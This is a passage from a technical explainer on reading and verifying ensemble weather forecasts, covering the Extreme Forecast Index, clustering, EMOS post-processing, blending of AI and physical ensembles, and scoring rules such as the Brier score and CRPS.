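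A threshold probability does not show how far the members exceed the threshold. In a 50-member ensemble, a 30% chance of more than 50 mm of rain could mean 15 members with 51 mm or 15 members with 150 mm, and these are very different forecasts for a dam operator.

### Percentile plots for one place

A percentile plot, or meteogram, shows more of the distribution, but for only one place. At each time step, ECMWF draws a box from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the members, with a line at the median, narrower boxes out to the 10th and 90th percentiles, and thin lines to the lowest and highest members. Buizza and Richardson show the plot for Istanbul from the forecast of 27 July 2017. That forecast included unusual rain on 28 and 29 July and, on the 28th, a maximum temperature close to the lowest the model produces there at that time of year.

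These plots do not show whether the members fall into groups. If a cold front might pass before or after midday, some members will predict a warm noon and others a much cooler one. ECMWF's *Meteograms* points out that the boxes then stretch to cover both groups, as they would if the members were evenly spread.

The plots also rank the members separately for each variable and time step, so readers cannot follow a single member across the plot. If most members are below freezing and many have heavy precipitation, that might mean snow, but the wet members could be the warm ones. Similarly, if every member has rain in exactly one of the day's four six-hour periods, with a quarter of the members in each period, the median rainfall is zero in all four periods even though every member has a wet day. UCAR's *Box and Whisker EPSgrams*, an American training guide, therefore warns forecasters not to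 add up six-hour medians to get a median for the day.

### The Extreme Forecast Index

A probability alone does not show whether the weather would be unusual. A 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain in six hours would not be extreme for New Delhi in July but would be for Cairo, according to ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index*. The index compares the ensemble with the model's own climatology for the same place, time of year and lead time.

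ECMWF builds that climatology from re-forecasts, forecasts for past dates made with the current model. The version of the system introduced in 2024 used start dates from a five-week period in each of the previous 20 years. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* gives the total as 20 years × 9 start dates × 11 members, or 1,980 values for each place and lead time. Until 2015 there were only about 500, too few to sample the extremes of the distribution well. Comparing forecasts with the model's climatology rather than the observed one cancels some of the model's errors. If the model always forecasts too much wind on a certain coast, its climatology has too much wind there as well, so the forecast for an ordinary day does not look extreme.

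For each probability p, take the value that the model's climatology stays below with probability p, and let F(p) be the share of today's members below that value. The index is

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp.

If today's ensemble matches the climatology, F(p) = p and the index is 0. The index is 1 if every member is above anything in the climatology, and −1 if every member is below. The square root gives more weight to differences in the tails. If all members were exactly at the climatology's 90th percentile, the index would be 0.59, and at the 99th percentile it would be 0.87. ECMWF's rule of thumb is that values from 0.5 to 0.8 mean unusual weather is likely, and values above 0.8 mean very unusual or extreme weather is likely. On 27 July 2017, the map of the index highlighted south-eastern Europe for extreme gusts and rain two days later.

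The index works best when most members agree. If 80% of the members are distributed like the climatology and 20% exceed everything in it, then F(p) = 0.8p and the index is only 0.2. That is far below the usual warning levels, even though the ensemble gives a one-in-five chance of a value higher than any the model has produced there at that time of year. The index also gives the same weight to a member that far exceeds the climatology's maximum as to one that only just reaches it.

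ECMWF added a second index, the Shift of Tails, to deal with this. It compares the upper tails of the two distributions and is positive when at least 10% of the members forecast an extreme, according to *Extreme (Xarray)*, documentation for the earthkit-meteo software package. Neither index measures harm. Slides from EUMeTrain, which trains forecasters, give the example of 2 mm of rain in a desert, which is extreme but hardly dangerous.

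### Why the average misleads

The most obvious way to summarise 51 forecasts is to average them. Beyond the first few days, the ensemble mean is on average more accurate than the unperturbed control member, especially for pressure and temperature, and it changes less from one day's forecast to the next. Averaging achieves this by removing features that differ between members, so the mean may not show a storm that appears in some of them.

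An ensemble of 50 members might forecast a storm on a coast with five towns. Each member brings winds of 100 km/h to one town and 20 km/h to the other four, and each town is hit in ten members. The mean wind is 36 km/h in every town, so a map of the mean shows a breezy day even though every member contains a dangerous storm. A map of threshold probabilities is better because it shows a 20% chance of the storm in each town, but it does not show the 100% chance that one of the towns will be hit.

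The mean also fails when the members split into two groups at a single place, as in Ehrendorfer's example. If 26 members forecast a noon temperature of 15°C and 25 forecast 27°C, the mean is about 21°C, which no member forecasts. The median is no safer, because it is 15°C but would jump to 27°C if just one member switched from 15°C to 27°C.

ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting* adds that an average of weather maps is not a state the atmosphere could be in. For example, the average cloud may not match the average rainfall. As the members drift apart, averaging also smooths out differences in pressure, so a forecaster who estimates the wind from the averaged pressure map will tend to underestimate it. ECMWF recommends showing the mean together with probabilities, such as the chance of a gale.

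### Clusters: a few scenarios with weights

Forecasters can group similar members and show one real member from each group, which avoids averaging across groups. In the forecast of 27 July 2017, ECMWF's algorithm sorted the 51 members into clusters of 31, 11 and 9, based on the weather over Europe three to four days ahead. Because the members are equally likely, the counts give the three scenarios probabilities of about 61%, 22% and 18%. A forecaster could look at three short sequences of maps instead of 51.

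Ferranti and Corti (2011), in *New clustering products*, describe the method. The algorithm compares the members by the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up, because this traces the large-scale flow. It makes the comparison over a period of days, so two members must develop in similar ways to end up together. The calculation has four steps:

1. It describes each member by a small set of numbers, which measure how strongly the member shows each of the main patterns of variation in that day's ensemble. The patterns it keeps account for at least 80% of the variance.
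2. For a given number of clusters, it picks that many members at random as starting centres, assigns every member to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. It does this from many random starts and keeps the grouping with the greatest separation between clusters relative to the variation within them.
3. It tests whether the grouping is stronger than one would expect in artificial data with no real groups. If no grouping passes, the ensemble counts as a single cluster.
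4. It picks the member closest to each cluster's centre to represent that cluster. This is a complete model run, so its wind, cloud and rain are consistent with one another.

In the 2017 case, the three representative members had nearly the same low pressure over south-eastern Europe. Somebody in Istanbul could therefore ignore the differences between the scenarios, which mattered only elsewhere in Europe. The percentile plot for the city also showed little spread in the wind at that time.

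Scenarios can also reveal a change that a single forecast would miss. In a forecast from 2 February 2011, the clusters had 22, 15 and 14 members. All three representative members had strong westerly winds across the Atlantic on day 5, but only the one for the largest cluster still had them on day 7. The other two clusters contained 29 of the 51 members, so the large-scale flow was more likely than not to change, even though the most likely scenario showed no change.

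Ferranti and Corti measured how much information clustering loses. They took forecasts from January to November 2010, replaced every member with the representative of its cluster, and calculated the CRPS. The weighted scenarios did worse than the full ensemble but significantly better than the same number of members picked at random, which did no better than the ensemble mean.

The weights are approximate. With 51 independent members, the weight of a scenario that appears in 9 of them has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The number of clusters doesn't measure uncertainty, since members can be far apart without forming groups. The representative is the most typical member of its cluster, so it doesn't show the cluster's worst outcome. A user who worries about the worst case should ask to see the worst member too.

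The grouping also depends on which variable is used to compare members. Members that are similar at a height of 5.5 km can differ in their weather at the ground, and Ferranti and Corti advise people who care about surface weather to cluster on surface variables. *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts* (Gainford, 2025) examines clusters based on where heavy rain falls.

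### Separate probabilities do not give a joint one

Suppose two towns each flood in 15 of 50 members, so each has a 30% chance of flooding. The chance that both flood depends on how many of those members are the same.

| Which members flood the towns | Both flood | At least one floods |
|---|---|---|
| The same 15 members | 30% | 30% |
| Unrelated (independent) | 9% | 51% |
| No member floods both | 0% | 60% |

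All three cases are compatible with the same two forecasts of 30%. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Multiplying the two probabilities, which gives 9% here, is correct only if the events are independent. Two towns on the same river would be closer to the first row, while two towns on either side of a storm's possible track could be closer to the last.

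Forecasters can estimate the probability of two events happening together by counting the members in which both happen. ECMWF does this for a few useful pairs, such as strong gusts with heavy snowfall, which cause drifting, and strong winds with high waves, which are dangerous at sea. For any other combination, a user has to go back to the original members, because the separate probabilities don't show how often the events coincide. Similarly, if a review of an AI's plan listed only a probability for each harm, the reviewer would need the simulated runs to work out how likely two harms are to happen together.

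The right summary therefore depends on the decision. A resident of one town needs only the 30%. A fire service with enough pumps for one town needs the chance that both flood, and an insurer of both towns needs the total damage in each member.

### Correcting the members with past cases

All these summaries treat the share of members as a probability, but raw ensembles have systematic errors. Their forecasts for a station may be too warm, for example because the model's grid cannot represent the valley where the station stands, and they often have too little spread. Post-processing corrects such errors by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

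The standard simple method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). For temperature, it replaces the members with a bell-shaped distribution that has

mean = a + b · (ensemble mean),

variance = c + d · (ensemble variance).

The numbers a and b correct the average error, and c and d correct the spread. If d is zero, the ensemble's spread contains no useful information and the uncertainty is the same every day. Forecasters usually choose the four numbers that give the lowest average CRPS over a set of past cases.

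Suppose past cases for a station give a = 1, b = 1, c = 1.75 and d = 0.5. Today's ensemble has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The corrected mean is 21°C and the corrected variance is 1.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.25, so the standard deviation rises to 1.5°C. If both distributions are treated as bell-shaped, the chance of a temperature above 23°C rises from 0.1% to 9%. On another day with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3°C, the correction reduces the standard deviation to 2.5°C, and the chance rises from 16% to 21%.

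The method needs many comparable cases, because errors differ between places, seasons and lead times. They also change whenever a weather service changes its model, and the new model may have run for only a few weeks. Re-forecasts can supply up to 20 years of cases with the new model, but they take a lot of computing. Many forecasters instead use a sliding window of recent forecasts.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, used a 60-day window to correct wind forecasts from ECMWF's physical and AI ensembles at 9,246 weather stations, after a 30-day window gave unstable results at lead times beyond 10 days. In the test period, September to November 2025, both raw ensembles had a worse average CRPS than a climatology made from each station's 50 most recent observations. After correction with EMOS, both beat the climatology significantly up to day 11. The raw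 AI ensemble had been about 4% worse than the physical one, and the correction removed most of that gap.

EMOS is weaker in the tails, where it has few cases to learn from, since a 60-day window contains only about three days from the windiest 5%. When one of those days was exceptionally windy, the fit sometimes produced absurd values for the centre and width of the distribution, and Kocsis and Baran had to add a penalty to prevent this. The assumed shape of the distribution can also be wrong. They used a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative, and compared it with quantile regression, which estimates each percentile separately without assuming a shape. EMOS had the better overall score up to day 7, but after day 7 it was significantly worse for the 95th percentile, and the gap grew with lead time.

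Correcting each place separately also loses the link between places. EMOS gives each of the two towns its own distribution, so there are no longer shared members in which to count joint floods. A common fix is to draw 50 values from each corrected distribution and assign them to the original members by rank, so that the wettest member in each town remains the wettest there.

### Blending AI and physical ensembles

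Post-processing can also combine ensembles from different models. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested whether ECMWF's AI ensemble improves on the Met Office's high-resolution ensemble for the UK. They forecast temperatures at more than 100 British sites from November 2024 to January 2025, up to five days ahead. For each temperature from −10°C to 30°C, they calculated the share of members in each ensemble that forecast a higher temperature. They then averaged the two shares, giving 80% of the weight to whichever ensemble was more skilful at that lead time. Because this method averages probabilities rather than temperatures, if members cluster around two different temperatures, the combined forecast keeps both clusters.

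The blend had a lower CRPS than the better of the two ensembles at every lead time. The weights benefited slightly from hindsight, because Sop Nkuiate and colleagues decided which ensemble was more skilful using the same months they used to test the blend.

The improvement did not depend on one of the models being an AI. Blending the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's physical ensemble worked almost as well, while blending ECMWF's two ensembles with each other was worse at almost all lead times. A formula for the CRPS of a blend with weights w₁ and w₂ helps to explain why:

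CRPS(blend) = w₁ · CRPS₁ + w₂ · CRPS₂ − w₁w₂ · D.

D measures how much the two forecast distributions differ, and it is never negative. A blend therefore always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts' scores, and it gains more when the parts disagree more. At 48 hours, this disagreement lowered the CRPS by about 12% for the blend of the Met Office ensemble with the AI, and by about 9% for the blend of ECMWF's two ensembles. ECMWF's ensembles are related because the AI learned from data made with the physical model. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues emphasise the value of diverse models, but their figures suggest that the skill of the individual ensembles mattered more, since the best blends gave most of their weight to the Met Office ensemble, which was the best single forecast up to day 4.

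A separate experiment tested EMOS before and after blending. It gave equal weight to the Met Office's global ensemble and the AI ensemble, and based the EMOS corrections on a single month of past cases. EMOS improved the AI ensemble about as much as the physical model's ensemble, and blending the corrected ensembles gave better forecasts than blending the raw ones. Applying EMOS again to the blend helped further, especially at short lead times.

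The second correction is useful because a blend of two reliable forecasts can be unreliable. If two forecasters with different evidence each give rain an 80% chance, the average is still 80%, although the combined evidence may justify a higher chance. The experiment compared the corrected forecasts by their average CRPS, which mostly reflects ordinary days, so it doesn't show whether the corrections also help with rare extremes.

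## Checking whether the probabilities can be trusted

A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance seems to be safe whatever happens. If it rains, 30% was not zero, and if it stays dry, the forecaster said that was more likely. People therefore object that a probability forecast can never be wrong. For a single forecast they are nearly right. As Bröcker and Smith point out in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (2006), it is difficult or even impossible to evaluate one usefully. (The exceptions are forecasts of 0% and 100%, which a single outcome can refute.)

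A long series of forecasts can show that the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 10 days, and it rains on 5 of them. The forecaster may just have been unlucky, because a reliable forecaster would see five or more wet days about 15% of the time. If it rains on 50 of 100 such days, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, since the chance of at least that many wet days is about 2 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the days are independent. Wet and dry days tend to come in spells, so 100 consecutive days provide less evidence than 100 independent ones.

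### Reliability diagrams

Forecasters can check many probabilities at once by grouping past forecasts by stated probability and working out how often the event happened in each group. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, and the points lie close to the diagonal if the forecasts are reliable. If the event happens after 20% of the forecasts that gave it a 10% chance, and after only 80% of those that gave it a 90% chance, the forecaster is overconfident and should move both probabilities towards the middle.

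Some scatter around the diagonal is due to chance. With 1,000 forecasts of 30%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but with 20 forecasts it is about 10 points. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* therefore tells users to check how many forecasts each point is based on, and to trust the diagram less where there are few. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds a band that contains 90% of the curves a reliable forecaster would produce by chance.

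The shape of the diagram can also depend on how the analyst groups the forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposed a method that removes this choice, so that two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. The method sorts the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. For example, if the event happened after 25% of the forecasts that gave it a 20% chance, but after only 15% of those that gave it a 30% chance, the method would merge those two groups.

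### Spread and error

A reliability diagram tests one event at a time, such as more than 5 mm of rain. Forecasters also want to know whether the ensemble as a whole has the right spread. If reality behaves like one more member, then on average

squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/M) · variance of the members,

where M is the number of members. With 50 members the correction is only 2%, so the spread should be about as large as the typical error of the mean.

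Errors in the observations can make an ensemble's spread look too small. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 1.5°C and its mean typically differs from the measured temperature by 1.8°C. If the measurements have an independent error of 1°C, the mean's typical distance from the true temperature is √(1.8² − 1²) = 1.5°C, which matches the spread.

Spread and error can also match on average but differ widely in individual cases. If the spread is 1°C and the error 2°C on half the days, and the reverse on the other half, the averages are equal but the spread is misleading every day. To address this, *Xaurora* (2026), which describes a neural-network ensemble, sorts grid points into 14 bins by spread and compares spread with error in each bin.

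### Rank histograms

When the 50 members are sorted from lowest to highest, the observation can fall in any of 51 positions: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. In a reliable ensemble each position is equally likely, so the observation lies above every member about 2% of the time and outside the ensemble's range about 4% of the time. A rank histogram counts how often each position occurs over many forecasts.

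Ideally, the histogram is flat. If the observation lies above every member in 100 of 1,000 forecasts instead of the expected 20 or so, and below every member just as often, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble probably has too little spread. A hump in the middle suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests that the members are generally too high or too low.

However, unreliable ensembles can also have flat histograms, according to the abstract of *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are too low by the same amount, and the third's are too wide. Every forecast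 is wrong, but the combined histogram is almost perfectly flat.

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, found a similar failure that could easily occur in a real weather centre. They simulated 100,000 forecasts by a 50-member ensemble whose members varied too much from one occasion to the next, with four times the variance of reality. The spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat. But when the members were far above or below normal, reality was usually much closer to normal. These errors cancelled out over the whole set. A reliability diagram revealed the problem, because the ensemble gave far too high a probability to an event that happened 5% of the time. When the members varied too little, both checks again looked perfect, but the ensemble gave such events too low a probability.

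Dirkson and Buehner argue that such behaviour is plausible in operational ensembles. Many centres tune their ensembles mainly by comparing spread with error, and a centre that does only this could improve the match between the two while making its forecasts worse.

### Reliability is not enough

A forecaster who always gives the climatology as the forecast is reliable but adds no information to it. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues also included such a forecaster, along with an ideal one who knew everything that could be known about the current situation. The climatological forecaster's 90% ranges contained the outcome in 90.7% of cases, and the ideal forecaster's in 90.0%. But the climatological forecaster's ranges were 4.65 units wide, while the ideal forecaster's were only 3.29.

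To compare forecasters who differ in both reliability and sharpness, one needs a score that takes account of both.

### The Brier score

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual choice is the Brier score,

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take ten days, three of them wet:

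| Stated chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 2 × 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.67 |
| 10% | 7 | 1 | 0.9² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.87 |

The total is 1.54, so the Brier score is 0.154. Someone who said 30% every day would have scored (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21. The skill score is the fractional improvement over this baseline:

skill = 1 − 0.154/0.21 = 0.27, or 27%.

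A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%. A forecast with zero skill is no better than the baseline, and one with negative skill is worse.

The Brier score also splits into three parts:

BS = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. It is 0.002 here, because the stated 70% and 10% were close to the observed 67% and 14%. Resolution, which measures how far the frequencies in the groups differ from the overall 30%, is 0.058. Uncertainty is the baseline's score, 0.21. Nearly all the difference between this forecaster and the baseline comes from separating the wetter days from the drier ones. A constant forecast of 30% has a perfect reliability term of zero, but its resolution is also zero.

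Ten days are far too few to establish skill. If one of the two wet days in the 70% group had stayed dry, the forecaster would have scored 0.194 against 0.17 for the constant forecast of 30%, a skill of −14%.

The choice of baseline also matters. In this example the 30% comes from the same ten days, so nobody could have known it in advance. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) avoids this problem by testing forecasts for 2021–2025 against a climatology based on 1999–2019. Its climatology also varies with the time of year, so a forecaster can't seem skilful just by knowing that July is warmer than January.

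### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score does the same job for quantities such as temperature. For members x₁ to x_M and an observation y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σₘ Σₙ |xₘ − xₙ|.

The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second is half the average distance between members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself.

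Suppose the members are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the observation is 3. The distances to the observation are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which average 1. The distances between members add up to 20 over the 16 pairs, so the second term is 20/32 = 0.625. The CRPS is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. The ensemble mean of 2.5, issued on its own, would have scored 0.5. The CRPS therefore puts ensembles and single forecasts on the same scale, in the units of the observation.

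The CRPS is also the Brier score added up over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the share of members at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observation is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Between 1 and 2 the ensemble gives a 25% chance of a value at or below the threshold, and the observation is above it, which contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. Between 2 and 3 the contribution is 0.5² = 0.25, and between 3 and 4 it is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. The total is again 0.375.

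A small ensemble scores worse than a large one drawn from the same distribution, which makes the score unfair for comparing the underlying models. A common correction replaces M² in the formula with M(M − 1). In the example, this lowers the score to 0.167.

### Why a scoring rule must be proper

Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome might seem simpler, but it can reward overconfidence. On the ten days above, the forecaster's average error would be 0.28. Rounding every 70% up to 100% and every 10% down to zero would reduce it to 0.20, even though the rounded forecasts are clearly worse, since rain fell on one of the days given a zero chance. The same rounding worsens the Brier score, raising it from 0.154 to 0.20.

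A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. The expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so for any q below one half the best strategy is to say 0%, and for any q above one half it is to say 100%.

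It is easy to invent an improper rule for ensembles by accident. One reasonable-looking example is to average the members' squared errors. Bröcker and Smith show that this average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the members, so removing the spread while keeping the same mean would improve the score. In the example with four members, the average squared error is 1.5, and four identical members at 2.5 would have scored 0.25.

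The usual argument for proper scoring rules is that they encourage honesty. Bröcker and Smith think proper rules are necessary even if nobody is trying to cheat, because an improper rule can rank a wrong distribution above the one the outcomes come from.

Proper rules can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) mentions that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. (The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score for weather forecasts in 1952, suggested that the Met Office's funding should vary with it.)

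Suppose an event happens on one day in 100. A forecaster who always says 0% gets a Brier score of 0.010, and one who always says 10% gets 0.018, which is worse. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty for calling something impossible that then happened, and the second gets 0.127. Anyone who worries about rare disasters may find the logarithmic score's ranking more sensible. But a raw ensemble of 50 members will often give a rare event a probability of exactly zero, so the logarithmic score is hard to use without post-processing.

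### The trap of judging only the disasters

Asking who predicted a disaster is a poor way to judge forecasters, because it leaves out the days when no disaster happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of a damaging storm on 50 days of the year and 0% on the rest, and storms strike on 10 of the 50. These forecasts are perfectly reliable. A second forecaster gives a 100% chance every day. On the 10 days with storms, the first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64 and the second's is a perfect 0. Over the whole year, the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.97.

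*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed the same effect with the CRPS. In its simulation of 10,000 cases, one third of the variance in the outcome was predictable. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, a climatological forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
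|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best among the cases with extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes usually combine predictable bad conditions with bad luck, which nobody can forecast. In this simulation, when the outcome was 2 standard deviations above normal, the centre of the perfect forecast was on average only 0.67 above. A perfect ensemble therefore looks too low to anyone who checks only the cases with high outcomes. The effect disappears when most of the variance is predictable. Selecting cases by the forecast, such as all the days with a stated chance above 50%, also avoids the problem.

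Courts can make this mistake as well as newspapers. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

The last column of the table shows a remedy, the threshold-weighted CRPS. It applies the integral formula only to thresholds above some extreme value t, and it averages over all cases, including those in which nothing extreme happened. With the members 1, 2, 3 and 4 again and t = 3, an observation of 6 gives a score of 0.75² + 2 × 1² = 2.56, a heavy penalty for missing an extreme. An observation of 1 gives a score of 0.06, a small penalty for the one member above 3. The rule remains proper, and the extremist again ranks last.

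The benefit of weighting is less clear. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighting helps when a forecast is good for the outcomes that matter and poor for others, because an ordinary score might lead people to reject it.

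### AI models, physical models and record-breaking weather

This problem has affected research on whether AI models can forecast extremes as well as physical models can. Published studies disagreed, and *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) traced much of the disagreement to the choice of score. The paper compared single forecasts, not ensembles, from ECMWF's physical model and three neural networks: GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu-Weather. The forecasts covered 2022, up to ten days ahead. It defined a record as a value beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

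When they averaged the squared errors only over cases in which a record occurred, the physical model was generally the best for heat, cold and wind. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, it was considerably worse than all three networks at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually the best. The figures for heat records help to explain why:

| Model | Records it missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
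|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physical model forecast too many heat records, while the networks forecast too few, probably because training on squared or absolute error pushes a network towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Scoring only the observed records ignores false alarms. The weighted squared error counts them, but it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Neither ranking treats the two errors equally, so a hospital worried about missing a heatwave could reasonably prefer a different model from a business that loses money whenever it shuts down unnecessarily.

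In June, the same team had proposed another approach in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026). They first turn each model's single forecasts into probabilities, then apply the threshold-weighted CRPS. For each place, variable and lead time, they use the record of which outcomes followed which forecasts to replace every forecast with a distribution of outcomes. The only constraint is that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution. If a model forecasts 34°C whenever 38°C follows, the method corrects the error, and the model's score still reflects the information in its forecasts.

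GraphCast beat the physical model by this measure on data from 2020, for every variable, type of record and lead time. The October comparison used the same method on different networks and a different year, and no model was consistently best. Most contained about the same amount of information about extremes, and the differences under the other scores came mainly from miscalibration.

This is encouraging for anyone who can correct the forecasts before using them, but the method fits the correction to the same cases it scores, so it measures potential performance. In a stricter test, corrections from 2018 and 2019 applied to 2020 largely preserved the ranking of Pangu-Weather and the physical model at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds, which had fewer cases to learn from.

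### How many cases rare events need

For a rare event, the precision of a check depends mainly on how many times the event happened. With k independent events, the observed frequency has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. Twenty-five events therefore give an uncertainty of about 20%, which is enough to tell a true chance of 1% from one of 2%.

| True chance of the event | Forecasts needed for about 25 events | Time at one forecast a day |
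|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 8 months |
| 1% | 2,500 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 68 years |

The share of correct forecasts is no shortcut. Someone who always says that a one-in-a-thousand event won't happen is right 99.9% of the time.

Weather services get enough cases by combining data from many places. The June study had about 20 million pairs of forecasts and observations for each variable and lead time, but these included only 28,490 record high temperatures and 3,500 record lows. The number of independent events was much smaller, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points for several days in a row. However, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of verification specialists, warns that combining places can hide differences in performance and bias the results towards the most common conditions, such as days without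 severe weather.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer approves 100 plans, each with a stated 1% chance of serious harm, and no harm follows, the 1% could be right. But even if the true chance were 3% per plan, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent cases without harm.

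## The record of weather ensembles, from days to seasons

ECMWF has run its ensemble every day since May 1994, so it has nearly 12,000 days of probability forecasts to compare with the weather that followed. Other centres have long records too, but a centre that scores only its own forecasts can choose the region, the observations and the baseline. Since October 2006, centres have therefore sent their ensemble forecasts to a shared archive called TIGGE, where researchers can score them the same way. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) reports 13 contributing centres.

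### How far ahead the forecasts are useful

One way to measure progress is to fix a level of skill and see how many days ahead forecasts still reach it. For temperatures about 1.5 km above the ground, ECMWF calls the ensemble useful as long as its CRPS is at least 25% better than climatology's. Between 1998 and 2022, the useful range grew by about a day and a half per decade in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

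Buizza and Richardson give the same rate for the height of the 500 hPa surface, which traces the large-scale flow. In their example, five-day forecasts in 2017 were as skilful as three-day forecasts in 2001, which is a slightly slower rate. In *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, O'Reilly and colleagues put the gain for weather forecasts in general at around one day per decade.

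Rain is harder to forecast because it depends on smaller features, but rain forecasts have improved faster. The ensemble's forecasts of daily rainfall were at least 10% better than climatology until about day 3 in 2002, and until about day 7 by 2017. A forecast can be 10% better than climatology with only a modest ability to tell wet days from dry ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a reliable forecaster who can only separate days with a 45% chance of rain from equally common days with a 15% chance would have a Brier score about 11% better than climatology's. Such forecasts are useful to a farmer who makes the same decision every week, but they do not settle a one-off decision such as whether to cancel a wedding.

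Some of the improvement in any one year could be luck, because some years are easier to forecast than others. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, the centre's annual report on its own performance, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) account for this by also scoring forecasts from the older model version behind ERA5, which stays the same from year to year. To compare these single forecasts with an ensemble, they turn each one into a bell curve based on forecast errors over the previous 30 days. If both systems get worse in the same year, the weather was probably harder to predict. For example, ECMWF's single forecasts of rain and the ERA5 forecasts both lost skill from 2022.

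The five-day ensemble forecasts reached their highest skill so far, measured against ERA5, after the November 2024 upgrade, which also replaced SPPT with SPP. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call this the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. At day 10, the scores vary more from year to year and the benefit is harder to see.

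### Large errors near the ground

ECMWF also tracks how often the ensemble is badly wrong. It counts a temperature forecast as a large error if its CRPS is above 5°C, which means most members were far from the observed temperature. Over 20 years, the share of such forecasts fell from about 7% to 3%. Large errors are still about twice as common in winter as in summer. For wind, where the threshold is 4 metres per second, the share fell in recent years from a little under 4% to 3%.

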